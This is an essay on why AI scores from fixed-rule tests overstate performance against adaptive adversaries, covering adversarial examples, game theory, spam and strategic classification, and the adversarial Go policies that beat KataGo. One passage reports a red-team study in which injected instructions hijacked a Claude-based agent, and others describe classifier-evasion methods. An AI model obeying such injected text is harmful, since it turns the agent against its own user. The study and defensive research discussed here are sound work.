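# Why AI Results Under Fixed Rules Mislead About Performance Against Adversaries Who Change Them

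## Fixed rules, adaptive opponents and what a test score measures

Developers, buyers and regulators commonly judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by a test score, such as the number of games it wins, simulated missions it completes or benchmark questions it answers correctly. Most of these tests are fixed-rule environments, where the allowed moves, the inputs and the scoring do not change in response to the system under test. Many of these systems are then used where somebody wants them to fail. Spammers study filters, fraudsters study bank controls and armies study each other's sensors, and they all adapt to what they find. How well a score from a fixed-rule environment predicts performance against such opponents is an open question in machine learning, computer security and military affairs.

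The board game Go and payment fraud lie near opposite ends of the range. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against copies of itself, beat an earlier, superhuman version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) lists the advantages such games give a machine: both players see the whole board, a computer can simulate play perfectly, and the goal is a single number, plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Full visibility is not essential, since the poker program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play without seeing their cards. But poker, like Go, has fixed rules and one measure of success.

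Payment fraudsters are not bound by fixed rules. Kamlesh Harry of Nasdaq Verafin, a vendor of fraud-detection software, reported the British figures for 2025 in an article for the banking trade body UK Finance (2026). Losses from unauthorised fraud, where the criminal makes the payment, fell by 5 percent to £703.4 million. Losses from authorised push payment scams, where the criminal persuades the customer to make it, rose by 19 percent to £576.4 million. Harry attributes the shift to criminals targeting customers after banks strengthened their controls. A control that looks for intruders in an account has little to detect when the account holder sends the money, however well it scored on past intrusions.

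### Average case and worst case

A static test is a test on cases or attacks that the testers chose before they saw the system and never revised. It usually measures average-case performance: the testers run the system on some hundreds or thousands of cases and take the mean. Worst-case performance is the result on the most damaging inputs that an opponent could supply. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give one common measure of it:

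$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an ordinary input with the correct label *y*, *f* is the system, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the system's answer gets worse. The maximum represents the attacker, who may replace *x* with any *x′* whose distance *D* from *x* is below the limit *ε*, and picks the one that gives the highest loss. The outer *E* averages over ordinary inputs. Without the maximum, the expression is the average loss that a static test estimates. The maximum usually can't be calculated exactly, because nobody can try every permitted *x′*. Testers have to search for bad inputs instead, and a weak search makes the system look safer than it is.

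Performance on random tests can differ greatly from performance against an adversary. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the fault, but an opponent who can search for the failing input does not depend on luck. Systems optimised for accuracy alone also tend to do worse on robustness, meaning worst-case performance, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

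### Attackers who see the system first

An adaptive attacker observes a particular system and revises the attack to suit it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an attack counts as adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defender has completely specified the defence. If the defender then modifies the defence, the attacker may revise the attack again.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why the order of play matters. An attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train a better model on them. Once the attack depends on the model's parameters, the defender no longer has a fixed distribution to learn.

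The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured this effect on an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) concerns a form of prompt injection in which an attacker places instructions in material the agent reads so that it serves the attacker instead of its user. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in the public test suite succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red team, a group assigned to make the system fail. The red team developed new attacks against the same model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

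Neither figure means much without a threat model, which states what attackers want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. Their knowledge can range from "white-box" access to the model's full internals to "black-box" access, where they can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Their resources, called the attack budget, include computing, queries, money, time and attempts. When CAISI allowed 25 attempts at each attack instead of one, the average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57 to 80 percent. An attack success rate can therefore be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which the attacker eventually succeeds, and the two should not be treated as the same measure.

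Researchers must also respect threat models that criminals can ignore. Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone trying to break a published defence must stay within the threat model its designers stated. An attack outside that model may be important to know about, but it does not refute the designers' claim. This is a sensible rule for science, since a claim without stated conditions is hard to test. But a defence can pass every test that follows the rule and still fail against an attack outside its threat model.

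### Four departures from the test

An opponent can depart from what a test assumed in four ways:

- Legal but unforeseen moves. The opponent keeps to every rule but plays in a way the system handles badly, as weak Go programs have done to superhuman ones.
- Altered inputs. A spammer draws an advertisement as an image, from scratch, so that the email filter does not recognise it.
- Disabled or deceived sensors and links. During the Vietnam War the United States dropped sensors into the jungle to find supply convoys, and the North Vietnamese could send empty trucks past them and use animals to set off the ones that detected urine.
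- A different goal, or a different part of the system. The fraudster leaves the bank's intrusion controls alone and talks the customer into paying.

The spam example is from Gilmer and colleagues. Rebecca Slayton describes the jungle sensors of Operation Igloo White in *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, a 2020 roundtable edited by Horowitz, Kahn and Ruhl.

Legal but unforeseen moves require no rule change. A program has high exploitability if a best response (the strategy that does best against that one fixed opponent) gains far more against it than anyone could gain against optimal play. The program's record against ordinary opponents may not reveal this. The other departures come from a rule-changing adversary, an opponent who gains by altering inputs, sensors, channels or objectives that the test held constant. Evidence about one departure does not automatically apply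 to another. A Go program's defeat by strange but legal play is no evidence about jammed radio links, and a filter that withstands altered emails may run on a server whose password has been stolen.

Laboratory work has concentrated on a narrow kind of altered input. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes that no human could notice, and found no compelling example. Their best-known counterexample concerns research showing that carefully designed stickers could make a vision system misread a stop sign. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash can instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

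*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on security evaluations of complete products, reports that attackers have methods other than specially crafted inputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI systems also face conventional cyberattacks on the platforms that run them, but leave those attacks to other taxonomies. A good worst-case score against altered inputs is an achievement, but it covers only one of the four departures.

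### Drift, new conditions and opponents who respond

Systems also fail after release even when nobody attacks them, and people often wrongly cite these failures as evidence about adversaries. Three situations need to be distinguished.

In the simplest case, the data change on their own. For example, customers' shopping habits change, and a fraud model trained on last year's purchases starts to flag legitimate ones. This is usually called concept drift, which *Learn to Adapt* (2022) defines as a departure of the data from the training distribution that shifts the true boundary between classes. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data.

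Sometimes a system moves to an unfamiliar environment whose rules stay fixed. Slayton's example is the Patriot, which was built to shoot down aircraft and ran for a few hours at a time in that role. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army used it against missiles and left it running for days, and a timing error in the software began to affect its performance. On February 25, the system missed a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Iraq fired the missile but did nothing to cause the error.

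Data can also change because an opponent responds to the system. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) calls this adversarial drift and gives three signs of it. Only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the deployed model because the attacker probes it before trying to evade it, and the change is always aimed at making the model fail. The dependence on the model is the most useful sign because it suggests a test, which is to ask whether the data would have changed in the same way if the defender had installed something else. Shopping habits and the Patriot's running time would have, but the empty trucks would have had no purpose without the sensors.

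Retraining a model after natural drift makes it fit current conditions again, at least for a while. When the change comes from an adversary, though, the adversary can then probe the retrained model. Retraining can also create another line of attack. *Learn to Adapt* points out that attackers can inject samples to mislead the drift detector, so that the system adapts to a change that is not natural.

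### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that fixed-rule results mislead has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that the scores leave out something that matters against an adversary, and the strong form is that they carry almost no information about adversarial performance. Carlini and colleagues assert something close to both within two sentences. They write that success against attacks that do not adapt is "necessary but not sufficient", then that testing against such attacks is "of very limited utility". They are writing about defences against altered inputs, not games or weapons.

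Missy Cummings, in the roundtable of Horowitz and colleagues, comes close to making the strong form of the claim about war. She argues that AI succeeded at chess and Go because the possible moves, however numerous, are known, and that a system that must reason about dynamic and uncertain surroundings is likely to be extremely unreliable. Much of her evidence, though, is about unfamiliar conditions rather than opponents. In one example, a vision system mistook ordinary road vehicles in odd poses for a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled. Paul Scharre, in the same roundtable, expects AI systems to reach adequate performance through testing on tasks that forces can rehearse in peacetime, such as take-off, landing and aerial refuelling, but he regards adapting to enemy tactics as "another matter entirely".

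The weak form is hard to dispute. The strong form has a logical problem, because a static test is more informative when the system fails it. Gilmer and colleagues note that a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one, so an attacker who adapts can still use any old attack that works. A system that does badly against known attacks is therefore vulnerable to adaptive attackers too, while a good score leaves its performance against them uncertain. The effort needed to adapt is a further complication, since they allow that a fallible malware detector may still be useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to change.

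A static test can give misleading scores and still rank systems correctly. Suppose two detectors catch 99 and 95 percent of attacks on a static test, but 40 and 20 percent once attackers adapt. The static scores greatly overstated how well both would do against adaptive attackers, yet a buyer who chose the higher-scoring detector chose the better one. The strong form of the claim requires the ranking to be wrong too, and showing that takes evidence on several systems under both kinds of test.

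### What kinds of evidence exist

Game theory proofs hold exactly for the game they describe, but nobody can list every move open to a fraudster. Experiments in games and simulations let researchers change one rule at a time and repeat the contest thousands of times. However, the researchers choose which rules change, and a real opponent may change different ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published AI defences against attackers who adapt. It gave the attackers large computing resources to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that took, so their success rates are poor forecasts of crime. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the general objection that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences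 against the sophisticated attacks in the literature. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats this objection for network intrusion detectors, whose internals a real intruder cannot normally see, though the objection also supports the paper's own case against paying for elaborate defences. Attackers who use only simple tactics are still a threat if those tactics work.

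Trials with human opponents, such as red-teaming competitions, add ingenuity that automated attacks often lack. But the organisers still choose the target and the prize, and contestants usually cannot win by bypassing the system.

Loss records and logs from deployed detectors come from real opponents with money at stake, but they do not show what losses a different control would have produced. In the British figures, unauthorised losses fell by less than £40 million while scam losses rose by roughly £90 million, so fraud moving pound for pound from one channel to the other cannot explain the whole rise. According to the press notes from UK Finance (2026), its members report the data themselves, and a case is a defrauded card or account, not a person. Detector logs have a worse gap, because an evasion that succeeds completely may never be logged.

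Reports from war cover all four departures at once, with opponents who have strong reasons to try them, but these reports are also the hardest to check. Scharre notes that the secrecy around military technology and the rarity of wars leave little realistic data. Cummings adds that a state may gain by pretending to have capabilities it lacks.

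## Theory: why a score against one opponent does not limit losses to another

Mathematics can settle part of the question without any data. It shows exactly what a test score guarantees, and which assumptions the guarantee needs.

### Static loss and adaptive loss

Suppose a static test has *n* cases, and *L(f, x)* is the loss when system *f* meets case *x*. The static loss is a plain average:

$$\text{static loss}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f,x_i)$$

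An attack *a* is a rule that turns each case *x* into an altered case *a(x)*. Let $A_B$ be the set of attacks that somebody with budget *B* can carry out. The adaptive loss is the largest average loss that any attack in the set can cause:

$$\text{adaptive loss}=\max_{a\in A_B}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f,a(x_i)\big)$$

On the same cases, this equals Carlini and colleagues' worst-case measure if the attacker can tailor the change to each input. It may be lower if the attacker must use one method for all inputs.

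If the attacker is allowed to leave the cases unchanged, as is usually the case, the static loss is a lower bound on the adaptive loss, but it doesn't limit how high the adaptive loss can be. A detector that misses 1 percent of the attacks in a test set may miss 1 percent of what an adaptive attacker sends, or all of it. A bigger attack budget allows more attacks and rules out none, so it can raise the adaptive loss but never reduce it.

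Even the lower bound fails when the attacker can't repeat an earlier attack. Once a bank cancels stolen card numbers, the thief can't use them to repeat last year's fraud, and the frauds he can still commit may cost the bank less.

When the opponent's objective changes, *L* has to be replaced. Suppose a test gives a guard one penalty point for each missed intruder, but the opponent now wants to keep the guard busy with false alarms while an accomplice robs a warehouse across town. The loss that matters is now a different function, and neither average of *L* bounds it from above or below.

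### Guarantees inside a fixed game

Game theory can supply the upper limit that a static test lacks, provided the game stays the same. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Write *u(p, q)* for the defender's average payoff when the defender uses strategy *p* and the attacker uses *q*. Either strategy may be mixed, which means that the player chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities. The attacker's best response to *p* is the *q* that makes *u(p, q)* smallest, and that smallest value is what *p* guarantees the defender. A minimax strategy is one with the highest guarantee. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game

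$$\max_p\min_q u(p,q)=\min_q\max_p u(p,q)=v$$

The number *v* is the value of the game. A defender who plays a minimax strategy averages at least *v* against anybody, including an opponent who knows the strategy and lacks only the results of its random draws. The exploitability of any other strategy is the amount by which its guarantee falls short:

$$\text{exploitability}(p)=v-\min_q u(p,q)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the value of the game is zero. A player who picks each move a third of the time averages zero against everyone and has an exploitability of zero. A player who always picks rock has an exploitability of one, because paper beats it every time. But if the only opponent available for testing always picks scissors, the rock player wins every round and the random player averages zero. The test ranks the rock player higher, although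 the random player would do better against an opponent who adapts. So the strong form of the claim, that fixed-rule scores fail even to rank systems correctly, can be true in a game with only three moves. Finding out how often it is true of real systems requires testing them.

In large games, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly. Researchers estimate it by training an opponent against a particular program, as they have done with superhuman Go programs. If the opponent plays poorly against the program, the estimate is too low.

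### A third door

A guard protects a building with two doors but can watch only one each night. The guard picks a door by tossing a coin, and an intruder picks one without seeing the result. The guard has a 50% chance of catching each intruder. No policy can guarantee a better chance, because the guard is at the less-watched door at most half the time and a careful intruder will use it. The coin-toss policy therefore has zero exploitability, and it would catch half of any test set of intruders on average.

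Once a third door opens, the best policy, by the same reasoning, is to watch each door a third of the time. The table gives the chance of catching an intruder at each door.

| Policy | Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: two doors at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| New: three doors at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Under the old policy the guarantee falls from 1/2 to 0, and the fall has two parts:

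$$\frac12-0=\left(\frac12-\frac13\right)+\left(\frac13-0\right)=\frac16+\frac13$$

The loss of 1/6 was unavoidable because the value of the game fell by that amount, and only a second guard or a lock could recover it. The remaining loss of 1/3 came from keeping the old policy and equals that policy's exploitability in the new game. The guard can recover it by changing the schedule. An owner who saw only the fall to zero might blame the guard for all of the loss or none of it.

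The collapse also requires intruders to know about the new door. If a share *s* of them use it and the rest use the old doors, the old policy catches (1 − *s*)/2 of intruders and the new one catches 1/3. The old policy is better until *s* reaches a third. A fixed-rule result can therefore carry over for a while against opponents who are slow to learn, but the owner needs a way to notice when they have learned.

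Suppose the guard reacts to a month of break-ins at door 3 by watching door 3 every night. Next month's intruders use door 1, and the guard catches none of them. Retraining a model on recent data can fail in the same way. Žliobaitė (2010) writes in *Learning under Concept Drift* that researchers who design methods for changing data most often assume, though they rarely say so, that the next case will come from the same source as the last. That assumption is reasonable for shopping habits, but an intruder who watches the guard can exploit it every month.

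### Self-play and cycles

Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, looks like a way to find unexploitable strategies without information about how opponents will play. In its idealised form, the system finds a best response to its current strategy, adopts it and repeats. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both sides have the same options and the value is zero, a strategy that even a best response cannot beat has zero exploitability by definition. If the loop reaches such a strategy, it is safe against every opponent in the game, including those it never faced in training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of methods that learn from reward, notes that self-play provably converges to such a strategy in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as chess and Go, where both players see the whole position.

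In other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the loop may never stop. The best response to a player who always picks rock is to always pick paper, the best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock again. Each generation wins every game against the one before, but the three-hundredth is as exploitable as the first.

Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive: A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) identifies the assumption that fails in such games, that an agent that beats its latest predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes the extreme case, a fully cyclic game, in which every improvement against one opponent comes with an equal loss against others. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*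 (2024) explains that transitivity allows strategies to be ranked in a single order. Without it, an agent's leaderboard rating depends on which opponents were in the pool.

Most real games are not fully cyclic. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) sorts a game's strategies into ranked clusters. A cluster's rank represents skill, and its size represents how much cycling there is at that level. A chess master beats a beginner even if there are many cycles among players of the master's strength, so a program can still make real progress through self-play by moving up from one cluster to the next.

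Fictitious play partly cures cycling by training the system to beat the average of its past opponents instead of only the latest. In rock-paper-scissors, that average drifts towards a third of each move, which is the minimax strategy. *DiffFP* (2025), which extends fictitious play to continuous control tasks, lists other reasons why practical training falls short of the ideal. Training can stall at a local minimum, a point from which no small change helps, or the program's architecture may be unable to represent the strategy it needs. In either case training stops because the search has failed, but from outside it can look as if there is no better strategy to find.

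The convergence proofs assume an exact best response chosen from all legal strategies. A neural network trained on a finite number of games only approximates one, and it gets little practice in positions that neither copy tends to enter during self-play. An opponent may therefore find unexpected but legal moves that work against it, even in Go. Even perfect convergence would not prepare the network for actions that the training game left out.

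### Opponents who pay to alter their inputs

Two papers applied these ideas to classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as spam and legitimate mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game in which the adversary can disguise malicious cases but does so only if it gains more than it loses from the disguise.

The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. A simulated spammer knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message. The results below are for the lightest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail.

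| Spam sent | Filter | Spam missed, of 481 |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Standard | 94 |
| Words added | Standard | 481 |
| Words added | Adversary-aware | 93 |
| Synonyms substituted | Standard | 408 |
| Synonyms substituted | Adversary-aware | 164 |

The static loss was about 20 percent and the adaptive loss was 100 percent. The adversary-aware filter allows for the possibility that an innocent-looking message is disguised spam. The spammer in this experiment assumed that the filter was still the standard one, so the new filter's result of 93 is not an adaptive loss, even though it seems to recover the whole difference when the spammer adds words.

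Dalvi and colleagues then let the two sides take turns, with the spammer learning an approximate model of each new filter. The aware filter did better than a standard one in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. The cycle resembled rock-paper-scissors: words that looked innocent became suspicious once spammers used them, so the spammers dropped them, and then the words looked innocent again.

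The experiment's most doubtful assumption is that each side knows everything about the other. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic. Dropping that assumption does not make defenders much safer, though, because an attacker can learn enough about a linear classifier to evade it. Lowd and Meek gave efficient procedures for doing this and showed that they work on real spam data.

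*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) considers a milder opponent. In its example, a school has learned that pupils from homes with many books do well, so it uses the number of books to decide admissions. Parents can then fill an attic with unread books. The model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and can change the input at a cost. Jury wants to classify people by their unaltered features. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it will turn a rejection into an acceptance whenever the change costs less than 2.

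A small example shows how Jury can anticipate this. Suppose a college wants applicants whose true score is above 10. Applicants can raise their recorded score without learning anything, but each point takes one unit of effort, and admission is worth two units to them. If the college publishes a pass mark of 10, everyone above 8 gets in. If it publishes 12, only applicants above 10 find it worthwhile to reach the mark, so the college admits exactly the people it wanted and avoids all of the loss it had at the lower mark. However, applicants between 10 and 12 must now spend effort to get a place they would have received without it if scores could not be gamed.

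Hardt and colleagues note that zero-sum models fit this problem badly, because both sides gain when a good college admits a good student. The same is true to some extent of crime. A spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything, even if that version would do the filter the most harm. The adaptive loss is therefore an upper limit on the loss that such a self-interested attacker will cause, and the actual loss may be much lower.

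The pass-mark trick works because the cost of a move depends only on separate values for the applicant's starting and ending positions. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable and give an efficient algorithm for them that comes arbitrarily close to Jury's best possible result. They prove that for general costs, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which treats strategic classification as one case of predictions that change what they predict, also describes the global optimum as intractable. These results concern the hardest instances, and a defender may not need a nearly optimal classifier.

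Defenders rarely know an opponent's costs, so Hardt and colleagues also tested what happens when a defender guesses them wrong. They used 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They guessed the cost to a spammer of each change, setting it high for removing a web link and low for changing the number of words. They then gave the algorithm a distorted version of these costs, while simulated spammers responded to the true ones. The algorithm still beat a standard classifier when there was even a small amount of gaming. This is good evidence that the method tolerates errors in the costs, but the simulated spammers could change only the 15 features in the model and could not, for example, hijack a trusted user's account. A later field experiment in Kenya put real people in the Contestant's place.

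Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is an easier protection than anticipation, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that secrecy can also make anticipation fail. Suppose the college keeps its pass mark of 12 secret and applicants believe it is 11.9. Applicants who can raise their scores to 11.9 stop there, so this error of 0.1 leads the college to reject every qualified applicant whose true score was between 10 and 12.

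Sometimes, though, nobody benefits from responding. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) examines classifiers that see only a noisy version of each person's features. With noise, a small change only slightly raises the chance of acceptance, whereas without noise it could guarantee acceptance. Under the costs the paper assumes, the ordinary cut-off then gives no one a reason to change anything. In that case, the static score also holds against an adaptive opponent, whose best response is to do nothing.

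### Small worlds and kind environments

All these models begin with a list of what the opponent can do. The statistician Leonard Savage faced the same limitation in his theory of individual choice, although it involves no opponents. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), he imagined a person who makes a single decision that provides for every contingency. He summed this up in the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with crossing a bridge when you come to it. Since nobody can consider every contingency, he proposed artificially confining attention to a world small enough to plan for in this way. He admitted that he could give no general criteria for choosing such a world, and left the choice to judgement and experience.

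In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) stresses that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Binmore adds that a game is a small world almost by definition. The two-door calculation was correct in its small world, but it contained no information about whether someone would build another door.

Savage's distinction is about unconsidered contingencies, which can arise without any enemy, as the Patriot's timing error did in 1991. An adversary deliberately searches for gaps in the defender's list. The defender can respond by adding an entry for "some door I have not thought of" and keeping part of the guard's time free for it, though how much time is again a matter of judgement. Binmore similarly says that somebody who could not examine every possibility in advance would be foolish not to think again when an unexamined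 one occurs.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. For example, a manager learns in a wicked environment if the firm hires only applicants with high test scores, because the manager never sees how the others would have performed. Another example is a New York physician in the early twentieth century who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues, and whose predictions always came true because his hands were spreading the disease.

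The physician's predictions were self-fulfilling, but an adaptive opponent has the reverse effect. When a fraud model predicts that certain payments are safe, criminals have a reason to make them unsafe. In both cases the judgement changes the target setting, and more practice in the learning setting does not reveal that change.

The framework concerns human intuition, so applying it to software extends it. Hogarth and colleagues also say they did not explicitly consider changing environments. They suggest that these are usually wicked but can be kind if people can infer the pattern of change from past experience, as with the seasons. This exception matters for adversaries too. The college that set its pass mark at 12 faced applicants who raised their scores whenever it was worth the effort, and it still made no mistakes because it could work out from the effort required who would do so.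 It therefore matters less whether the opponent adapts than whether the defender can list the opponent's options and roughly estimate the effort each would take.

### Institutions and stable rules

Something has to keep the list of options stable, and in commerce institutions do much of this. Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from this point in his essay *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He describes current AI as automated prediction, in the broad sense of filling in missing information. As prediction gets cheaper, he argues, good data and clear judgement about what to want become more valuable, because prediction depends on them. Data and judgement in turn depend on shared standards, enforceable agreements and settled expectations. Video games are the easy case because the goal is clear and there are millions of earlier games to learn from.

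Lindsay argues that war removes these supports. No authority enforces rules between the combatants, who bluff and break agreements, and even those on the same side disagree about their aims. Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell listed eight conditions in 2017 that favour machine learning, and Lindsay finds most of them hard to meet in combat. One is that whatever the system learns should not change quickly. Lindsay argues that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will undermine this condition for its own success. He also expects opponents to corrupt the data that AI systems rely on, and to move the fighting to places and targets the systems were not trained for.

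His main precedent is an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas argued that the software would need assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, and that the enemy could change some of their characteristics on the day of battle. Programmers normally make military software reliable by correcting it in the field, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

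Lindsay narrows his argument with several concessions. He writes that anarchy in war is never absolute, because geography, common practices and mutual restraint limit what combatants do. Armies are themselves institutions, and their doctrine and routines can generate usable data. He expects automation to work best in logistics, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis, and accepts that firing ranges and exercises can supply training data for some tactical tasks. War also meets one of the eight conditions fairly well, since commanders tolerate a good deal of error. On this view, "war" is too broad a category for a forecast, and it is more useful to compare tasks by how institutionalised they are.

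Part of the argument is also out of date. Another of the eight conditions is that a task should not require long chains of reasoning or common sense. That was a fair description of machine learning's limits in 2017, but current language models handle many tasks that require both. This weakens the case that combat is too complicated for AI. It does not affect the point about opponents, because a more capable system still has to act on data that an enemy can falsify.

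Fraud is a harder case for the theory. Banks have plentiful data, common standards, courts and a clear objective, yet criminals still move to whatever the controls do not cover. Lindsay himself says that shared institutions create opportunities for subversion. Strong institutions may therefore be necessary for AI to work well, but they do not stop adversaries from changing the rules. They do provide time and information, because a bank that loses money on Monday can study the records and change its controls on Tuesday. The missile defence Parnas wrote about would have had neither. Most wars fall between these two cases, and a long war gives programmers on both sides many chances to revise their software.

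## Experiments in Go: weak programs trained to beat superhuman ones

Idealised self-play would make a Go program unexploitable. Training an opponent against a real program shows how far that program falls short of this ideal. Early work trained such opponents against simulated robots that performed worse than people, so the robots' lack of skill could explain why they failed. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) ruled out that explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

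### Go, KataGo and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it. Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins, after White receives a bonus for moving second.

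David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo can play straight from those probabilities, but it usually runs a tree search first, which tries out sequences of moves, evaluates the resulting positions and spends more effort on the promising sequences. Each step of the search is called a visit, so the number of visits per move measures how much the program looks ahead.

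Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked was about as good as a weak professional without search, and that with more than about 128 search visits per move it was better than any human. At 4,096 visits it was far stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits took over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

### Training an opponent for one program

The attacking program started as a small network with random settings. The training differed from ordinary self-play in four ways:

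1. KataGo's network stayed frozen. The attacker played thousands of games against it, and only the attacker learned from them.
2. The attacker trained only on positions where it was its own turn to move. Training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo instead of exploiting it.
3. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In self-play, a program can assume that its opponent plays as it does, but here that assumption would be wrong. A cheap version of the search treated KataGo as if it played without looking ahead, and an expensive version ran KataGo's own search at every reply.
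4. The opposition got stronger in stages. A random network loses almost every game to a strong program, which makes it hard to learn from. The attacker therefore began against early versions from KataGo's published training history and moved up when its win rate passed a threshold. For the second of the two attackers described below, the researchers then gave the final version of KataGo more and more visits.

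The researchers had "grey-box" access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its internal settings. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass. Lan and colleagues had shown in 2022 that adding two stones to a position could make KataGo play badly with little search, but Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker that could force an opponent's moves could just make the opponent resign. The rules stayed the same in every win described below, and the attacker won with legal but unforeseen moves.

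### The pass exploit

The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker's play looked absurd: it secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. KataGo then passed as though it had already won, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. The scoring rules gave KataGo no credit for areas that still contained enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed early in 247 and lost all of those. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, when the true figure was 1.2 percent.

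Many Go players would say that KataGo won these games, because human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules they used, and that they had turned off its optional features for more human-like play. The losses were therefore genuine, but the exploit was fragile. With the version of its search that needed less computation, the attacker won only 15 percent of games once KataGo used eight visits.

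The researchers also wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games it played. But the patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whichever side moves first loses its stones. The patched program could not pass in these positions, so it had to make the losing move.

### The cyclic exploit

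The researchers next trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the attacker surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before, when it is too late to save the ring. The moves that would have saved it are simple, and according to Wang and colleagues, someone who has played for only a few months might find them.

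The attacker used 600 visits per move in every match below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
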